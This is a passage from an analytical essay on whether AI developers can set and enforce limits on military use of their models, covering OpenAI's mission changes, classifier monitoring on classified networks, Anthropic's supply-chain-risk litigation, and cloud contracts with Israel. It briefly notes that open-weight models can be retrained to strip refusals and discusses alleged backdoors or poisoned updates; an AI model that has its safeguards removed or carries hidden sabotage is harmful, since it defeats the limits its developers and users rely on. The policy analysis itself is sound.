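Companies can also reply that their missions never excluded defense, which is true of OpenAI. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from the OpenAI nonprofit's tax returns for 2016 to 2024, and no version mentions the military. The first described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and of helping the world build safe AI. By 2022, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 version is a single sentence that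 commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity".

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement. He concluded that the company was putting profit ahead of safety and that its boards would be harder to hold accountable (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

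In November 2025, five months after signing with the Pentagon, OpenAI released its 2024 return, which omitted "safely" from its mission. The return for 2023 had still included the word, so the older mission had not prevented the contract, and the omission does not explain OpenAI's military work.

Both supporters and opponents of the contract can cite a mission this broad. Supporters can argue that humanity benefits when democracies can defend themselves, and opponents can answer that the people a military targets are also part of "all of humanity". A judge would struggle to choose between these arguments from the wording alone, whereas a ban on "military and warfare" would have settled most cases.

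### Amendment, notice and the right to sue

Whether a company can abandon a commitment at a customer's request depends largely on who may change the text, whether they must warn anyone first, and who can sue to enforce it.

| Commitment | Who can change it | Required notice | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy or principles | The company | Normally none | Normally nobody, unless the policy is part of a contract |
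| DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google | The two parties, after one had bought the other | None known | Probably only the parties |
| Mission of OpenAI's business | The business, with written approval from the nonprofit that controls it | 21 days' notice to California's attorney general | Mainly state attorneys general |

Consumer-protection agencies can act against a company that deceives the public about its product, but it is hard to call a company deceptive if it publishes a new policy and then follows it. MIT's campus rule on classified research is no easier to enforce in court than a company's policy. But the provost had to tell a faculty committee about every exception, so people with an interest in the rule would learn of each one.

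According to Perrigo, when Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, it signed a contract agreeing not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google now sells that technology to armed forces. The two companies have since restructured, and the terms of the original agreement are not public, so it is unclear whether Google broke it or the parties replaced it. Any complaint about a breach would have had to come from DeepMind, which Google owned.

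OpenAI's mission has the most legal protection of the three, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and state officials supervise charitable assets. In October 2025, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares, but it alone can appoint and remove the directors.

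The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's business to have the same mission as its nonprofit. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it consents to a change in that mission. This gives the attorney general time to investigate and perhaps sue, but not a veto. The agreement does not mention usage policies or defense contracts, so OpenAI could delete its rule on weapons without giving this notice.

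Members of the public have little power to enforce OpenAI's mission themselves. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Someone who thinks a Pentagon contract violates the mission would normally have to persuade an attorney general to act.

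In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, critics of OpenAI's restructuring asked California's attorney general to take the company to court and stop the plan. OpenAI (2025) replied that there was no factual or legal basis for the claim that it had breached a "purported charitable trust". The attorney general negotiated conditions and let the restructuring proceed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Elon Musk, an early investor, also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its mission, but that in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while his case continued.

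### Corporate forms and defense contracts

OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee that might be able to stop a military deployment. The committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own risk limits. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, regards this duty as the most important concession the states obtained.

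It is unclear whether the committee could use this power to block a contract. Its authority covers the "deployment" of models, and installing one on a classified network is a deployment. Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier review that the attorneys general also count all the committee's decisions as safety and security issues. But OpenAI could reply that the committee judges whether a model is safe to release, not which customers should have it. The committee is not known to have blocked a defense contract.

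Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects directors to its board. This structure may have made it easier to refuse the Pentagon, because the directors could legally consider more than revenue. But Amodei and his colleagues conducted the negotiations, and the known record doesn't show that the trust or the company's legal form required them to refuse. The same structure had allowed them to give up most of their other restrictions. OpenAI, which has the same basic corporate form, accepted the standard that Anthropic rejected.

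Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, and Pichai had turned down the semi-independent board that Hassabis wanted for DeepMind. Such a board might have reviewed the Pentagon deal, but it could still have approved it.

A nonprofit's governing board did block weapons contracts in October 1969, when MIT's trustees barred the special laboratories from new work on operational weapons.

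## Whether limits can be checked and enforced on classified networks

MIT owned the laboratories whose weapons work its trustees restricted, so it could turn down a contract before signing it. An AI developer has to hold the Pentagon to its promises after the sale, often on a network its staff cannot access. If a military unit used a model for mass surveillance of Americans despite an agreement forbidding it, the developer would have to find out, and would then need either a technical means of stopping the use or a timely legal remedy.

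### Who could see a breach

The analyst who made the request would know about it, and a supervisor and the unit's lawyers might too. But they might not know that the supplier had forbidden it, especially if the restriction was in a license between the developer and an integrator.

Anthropic would probably not know if the Pentagon broke a limit on Claude's use on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ended when it supplied the model to the department or a prime contractor. Anthropic could not read the prompts or the monitor's risk scores. The company answered feedback and requests when the Pentagon tested a new model, so it might learn about a task that Claude did badly, but it was less likely to hear about surveillance that worked.

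A cleared engineer who noticed the surveillance would risk prosecution by describing classified details to a reporter or to colleagues without clearances. The engineer could complain to the Pentagon's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Those bodies mainly look for illegality, waste and abuse of authority, and might not pursue a lawful use that only the supplier had prohibited.

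A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model could ask, but Anthropic's experience gives it a reason not to. Michael's risk memo of March 2, 2026, written to support the designation, complained that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". The California court found no evidence showing whether the executive involved was worried about reliability, legality or something else. The D.C. Circuit, apparently describing the same episode, called it a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, and accepted that it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

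### What hosting, classifiers and cleared staff can detect

A developer that hosts its own model can learn much more about how it is used. It can log every request, notice that one account has suddenly uploaded millions of location records, and suspend that account. When users find a way around a filter, the developer can change the filter the same day.

A developer has these powers on a classified network only if the government lets the developer's people and software in. The developer would need cleared employees to read the requests that its classifiers flag, and an approved way to bring updates onto the network. OpenAI has cleared engineers and safety researchers, so its claim that it can verify compliance itself is plausible. But it has not said who reads the flagged requests or whether those readers may tell anyone outside the network about them.

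A classifier also processes only the text and data in a request, not the reason for the request or what the analyst does with the answer. A request to rank a list of people by "risk" can look much the same whether they are suspected foreign agents or American protesters.

Rare violations are hard to find even with a good classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military makes a million requests a day and ten are prohibited. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. If it only flags requests, someone with a clearance has to read more than a thousand a day to find the nine. If it blocks them, it also stops about a thousand legitimate requests a day, and commanders would soon want it removed.

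Cleared staff may know what a project is for, so they can supply some of the missing context, but seeing a use does not give them authority to stop it. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees "you do not get to make operational decisions". Altman also said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". This remark suggests that the safety stack depends partly on OpenAI's bargaining position, whatever rights the contract gives the company.

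| How the military runs the model | What the developer can see | What can block a request | What the developer can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on classified systems | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Refusals trained into the model | Only the next version, if the Pentagon accepts it |
| OpenAI's cloud deployment, as the company describes it | Requests its classifiers flag, and what its cleared staff learn | Trained refusals and OpenAI's filters | The filters and the model |
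| Gemini on isolated government servers, as Turner believes | Probably nothing directly | Trained refusals and filters, which Google must adjust on request | New versions and filters, if the government installs them |
| An open-weight model the military has downloaded | Nothing | Trained refusals, until somebody removes them | Nothing in existing copies |

The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can enforce usage limits only through legal claims. Meta's Llama license lets the company end a user's rights after a breach and requires the user to delete the model, but a downloaded copy works without a connection to Meta. The user can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. When Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, Meta could say they had violated its terms but had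 no way to switch off their copy. Any limits that the Pentagon's open-source suppliers place on downloadable models will be equally hard to enforce.

### The government's concession about a back door

The Pentagon originally justified Anthropic's designation by claiming that the company had too much technical control. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a March 17 court declaration, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off.

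His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government then told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would secretly "poison" an update before delivering it.

The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no back door to deployed models, because the government offered nothing to rebut the company's evidence. The government expressly conceded a slightly different point, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This makes remote sabotage by Anthropic very hard to believe. It also confirms that Anthropic could do little about a breach of its usage limits, because a network that prevents a supplier from switching off a model in battle also prevents it from noticing or stopping a prohibited use.

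In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Jones Walker, a law firm, predicted that the technical case for the second designation would fail if the judges read the evidence as the California court had.

The majority instead relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. He worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A trained refusal can fail a user at a bad moment, but the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov.

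Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's definition, a contractor poses "a certainty of manipulating" a product if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) highlights this passage as a warning to contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable. A developer that can only ask for a promise has little power to enforce it, but building a working filter may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the developer. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to exclude such a supplier, and the department accepted OpenAI's safety stack.

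### What the contract lets a developer do

If the developer found out about the surveillance, its options would depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary procurement contract, it would usually have to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act, as Tillipman explains. Money may satisfy an underpaid contractor, but it is hard to calculate what a developer loses when a unit uses its model to profile Americans, and most of the harm falls on people outside the contract.

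That act does not apply to other transaction agreements, which carry only the remedies the parties negotiate. A developer could ask for the right to inspect usage logs, suspend a particular unit's access or get a ruling within days from an arbitrator with a security clearance. None of the clauses that OpenAI has published includes a remedy.

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract", but it has not published the clause that would allow this. Suppliers generally can't terminate an ordinary federal contract as they might a private one, so OpenAI's right to do so depends on the wording it negotiated.

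Termination is also a clumsy remedy because, as Tillipman notes, it means withdrawing the technology entirely, after the prohibited use has happened. A developer would have to cut off the analysts who followed the rules along with the unit that broke them, so it might tolerate the breach instead. If the military holds its own copy of the model, the developer can demand that it stop using the copy but cannot force it to.

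The government may not let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In announcing the designation, Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

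Limits are also harder to check when a model reaches the military through an integrator. Even if Anthropic had won strong inspection rights in its prototype agreement with the Pentagon, those rights might not have covered Maven, which Palantir supplied. Tillipman warns that the developer's direct contract may not fully determine how the military uses a model in the field.

A court could order the Pentagon to stop, but Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation show how long that might take. In California, the company obtained a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued and a final ruling after more than five months. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse temporary relief and 200 days to decide the case, even though it had agreed to move quickly. It justified the refusal partly by weighing the needs of an active war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm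 to a single private company". Anthropic was contesting its exclusion rather than a misuse of Claude, so these times are only a rough guide. But judges would probably be just as reluctant if a developer asked them to stop an operation during a war.

Secrecy could also prevent a court from ruling on a dispute over usage limits. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two contractors and the government each claimed more than a billion dollars over a canceled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court left both sides where they stood when the suit began, because resolving the dispute would have exposed military secrets. A developer trying to prove how an intelligence unit used its model could face the same obstacle.

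### Claude in the war with Iran

Claude was still running in Maven when the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Michael indirectly confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", as Vincent reported. The US military has also confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

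Claude's role in Maven is known only from press reports. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets, as Tillipman notes. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, describes more generally how it was used to analyze intelligence data. These accounts are consistent, and Claude probably helped select targets. They do not establish how many targets it proposed or how carefully people checked them.

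International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reported in November that Iran has accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in its attacks. Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation adds little unless Iran produces evidence for it.

Hegseth's order allowed up to six months for a transition, so the military did not defy it by continuing to use Claude, although The Intercept described this as use "despite Hegseth's ban". The continued use shows that the Pentagon was relying on Claude in combat while calling its supplier a risk to national security.

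On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude was involved in choosing the target.

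*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. This is believable, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. He also said a human makes the final decision. Since he could not observe those decisions either, he was presumably relying on Pentagon policy or on what officials had told him.

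Even if Claude did suggest the school as a target, the strike may not have violated Anthropic's terms. The company prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but an officer who approves a target makes the human decision that the prohibition requires.

Newsweek also reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. Many officers may have shared the reviewing, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war, so the pace does not prove that approval was a formality. To find out, an investigator would need the Pentagon's records of who approved each target, how long the review took and what information the reviewer had. Anthropic's clause on weapons depended on a human decision that the company had no means of checking.

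### Microsoft and Project Nimbus

Cloud companies store their customers' data and run their customers' software, so they should be better placed than Anthropic to enforce their own usage rules. Two arrangements with Israel show that enforcement also depends heavily on the contract.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had intercepted the calls on a very large scale, and much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that Israel's military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

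After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers and searched its own business records, including accounts and internal messages. It did not open the customer's files, citing its privacy commitments. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry.

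Microsoft disabled services about seven weeks after the August story, without having to prove a breach in court. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data off Azure, within days of the story. Journalists had discovered the use, which Microsoft had missed even though the recordings were in its own data centers. Hosting let Microsoft cut off a service, but it didn't let the company learn what the customer was doing with it. Reporters would find it harder to expose a use on a classified American network.

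Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025, the same three outlets reported, citing leaked Israeli government documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service. The companies would face financial penalties for violating this ban. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to withdraw.

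The full Nimbus contract is not public. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work. This statement could be accurate even if Google has no right to enforce those rules by cutting off service. Google and Amazon can presumably disable an account as easily as Microsoft did, but under the reported terms, doing so would breach the contract.

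## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

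Taken literally, that last sentence covered a company that made boots for the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "secondary boycott", an order that makes third parties stop dealing with the target. She used the term in her August judgment in Anthropic's favor, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

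Civilian agencies reacted within days, although most had not been involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize it. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

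### From buying elsewhere to compelling supply

A government has several ways to respond when a supplier refuses its terms. The table lists them from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What the supplier loses | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Buy elsewhere | Future sales | The Pentagon signed up other suppliers and moved its work to them |
| Cancel contracts | Current sales | Several agencies canceled or suspended their use of Claude |
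| Exclude the supplier | The right to compete for covered work, including as a subcontractor | Hegseth did this under two laws; one court struck down the first exclusion and another upheld the second |
| Bar other contractors from dealing with it | Private customers that also sell to the military | Hegseth ordered this, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Compel supply | The right to refuse | Hegseth threatened this on February 24 but did not do it |

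Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic. A published summary of the D.C. Circuit case says it did. But the government told Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her own order blocking the government's actions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other work. A company that willfully disobeys can face a fine, and its managers can go to prison for up to a year. The power suits a factory that makes the right product but has a long waiting list. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because the company was already supplying Claude and the dispute was about the terms.

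It is uncertain whether the act could have removed those terms. Commerce Department regulations generally allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since it had never supplied a model without one. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and payment, or it could have had the Commerce Department override the exception. If the Pentagon had also demanded a model trained to refuse fewer requests, Anthropic could have said that it did not make that product. No court has ruled on these arguments.

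Judge Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling the company a danger. The two positions are not completely inconsistent, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But an official who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude would probably not force the company to keep supplying it.

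### Two designations under different laws

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies as well.

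| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the supplier is shut out of | The Pentagon's national-security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered information technology |
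| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 for the reason given in the last row. One, in San Francisco, challenged the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27. The other challenged the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had reserved such challenges for that court, so no trial judge heard the case first.

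Both laws require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". That was hard to show for a supplier that had offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of using a law that agencies rarely invoke.

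### The interim rulings of March and April

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the California case continued. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and misused section 3252. The injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

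The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction.

Anthropic asked the court in Washington to suspend the section 4713 designation until it decided the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. They accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they did not want judges to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

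After the two rulings, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain under section 4713, but it could not enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A contractor that makes boots, for example, could keep using Claude for its customer emails.

### The August judgment in California

On August 27, Judge Lin gave a final ruling on whether the three actions were lawful. She decided almost every claim for Anthropic, including its claims under the First Amendment (free speech) and the Fifth (due process).

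The government argued that the dispute involved no protected speech because Anthropic was only negotiating a contract. Judge Lin replied that Amodei had also told the public how he thought the government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied mainly on what officials had written to show that this speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his risk memo that the company had become a greater risk partly because it was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

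The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms privately. Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it a security clearance. The government also wrote in a court filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. That inference is open to doubt, because officials might never have looked for such a risk in a company that had just signed.

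The government has more freedom to manage its own employees and contractors than to regulate the public, so courts weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. The judge thought this test did not apply, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost under that test too, because it had shown no security reason for such broad measures.

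She held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. She cited a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Given a chance to respond, Anthropic could have explained that it had no back door into Claude.

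The judge also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which is aimed at covert acts by an adversary. An American company that openly insists on a contract term is not hiding anything. The Pentagon had broken its own procedures as well:

- Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, although the law requires this.
- Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
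- Michael's memo is dated Monday, March 2, the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation it was supposed to justify.

She concluded that the security explanation was probably a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. By April, according to news reports cited in the judgment, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had cited security as its reason for dropping Anthropic.

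Judge Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he lacked the authority to give such an order. It also lost against some agencies that had taken only temporary steps or done nothing.

### The September decision in Washington

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on September 25 that Hegseth had lawfully excluded Claude under section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Rao joined it.

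On the main question, the majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without having hostile intentions. CCIA quotes the majority's summary that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires a bad motive. Under those readings, Anthropic controlled the product's design by training Claude to refuse some tasks, which could deny the Pentagon a function.

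Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded from the law's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion. Because that was enough to decide the case, she did not reach the First Amendment question.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own explanations supported the opposite reading. The majority's one good textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in 2010. But "any person" describes who can create the risk, not what that person has to do. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often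 interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it.

The majority's definition is also very broad. It would cover a word processor designed to stop working when its license expires, because that "denies" a function. The majority could answer that an agency head must still find an exclusion necessary for national security, which would protect the word processor's maker in practice. But that leaves the limit almost entirely to the official who wants to use the power, and the court said it owed such officials "more deference" on security matters.

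The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's critical essay in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. The judges dismissed Hegseth's insults as rhetoric that "seldom provides a sound basis" for deciding whether an official action is lawful.

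The majority also rejected the due-process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. That opportunity came after the exclusion took effect. On June 4, three months after the designation, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration.

### Where the two courts disagree

Both courts can be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they interpreted different statutes. A company that trains refusals into its model could "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without being an "adversary" under section 3252.

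The two courts' conclusions about speech are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, and both courts examined his February 27 post. Judge Lin read Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as an objection to public pressure. Judge Katsas emphasized the parts of the post that demanded access for every lawful purpose.

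Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the Pentagon's terms and criticized them publicly, so the timing does not show which of the two the government was reacting to. The majority's best evidence is that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, while Judge Lin's is Michael's memo, which cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Judge Lin also reviewed broader measures than the majority did. A judge could reasonably see the boycott as a punishment and the Pentagon's refusal to have Claude in its own systems as a purchasing decision.

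Both courts leave the government free to choose another supplier. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Judge Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require it to continue the relationship. Anthropic never asked either court to make the Pentagon accept the company's two prohibitions. If Anthropic won completely, it would regain the right to compete for defense work, but the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and buy from a company that agreed.

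### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and Judge Lin's judgment. The company warned that the ruling exposes other American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

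The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant these petitions. But they are more likely to rehear a split decision that conflicts with another court's findings.

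The Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of March. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August judgment has since replaced the injunction, and overturning that judgment would take a separate appeal.

The September ruling concerned a different designation, so it did not cancel Judge Lin's judgment. The Pentagon may therefore use section 4713 to exclude Claude from its own contracts and subcontracts. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defense contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military.

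### The commercial effect on Anthropic

Nobody has published a measurement of the revenue Anthropic lost because of the government's actions. The largest figures are the company's own predictions. It told the California court that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if the full set of restrictions took effect. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

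The losses documented in court are much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it, and defense contractors began reviewing how much they relied on Claude. Some of these customers may have left later or bought less, but their inquiries alone don't show that Anthropic lost their business.

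The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and argued that the designation had done little harm. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force since March 26. The company grew while a court was blocking most of the restrictions, so its growth is weak evidence of what a lasting boycott would have done.

Losing its small prototype agreement with the Pentagon would barely have affected Anthropic, but the boycott was a serious commercial threat because it would have made every military supplier choose between the Pentagon and Claude. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and said their members feared similar treatment. A government can therefore influence many companies by threatening one, even if a judge later rules that it acted unlawfully.

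### Military recruiters and university funding

The US government has also used funding to overcome universities' objections to the military. In the 1990s, many law schools closed their career offices to employers that discriminated against gay applicants. This kept out military recruiters, because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. In 1994, Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which withheld Pentagon funds from universities that barred recruiters. Congress later extended the penalty to funds from several other departments, and in 2004 it required universities to give recruiters access at least equal to that of other employers.

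If a law school refused, the whole university could lose its funding, including grants for medical research. Harvard Law School made an exception for the military in 2002 after the Air Force warned that the university could lose more than $300 million a year. Vermont Law School and William Mitchell College of Law kept recruiters out and gave up their federal money. They could do this because they were independent law schools, with no medical or physics departments that would also lose funding.

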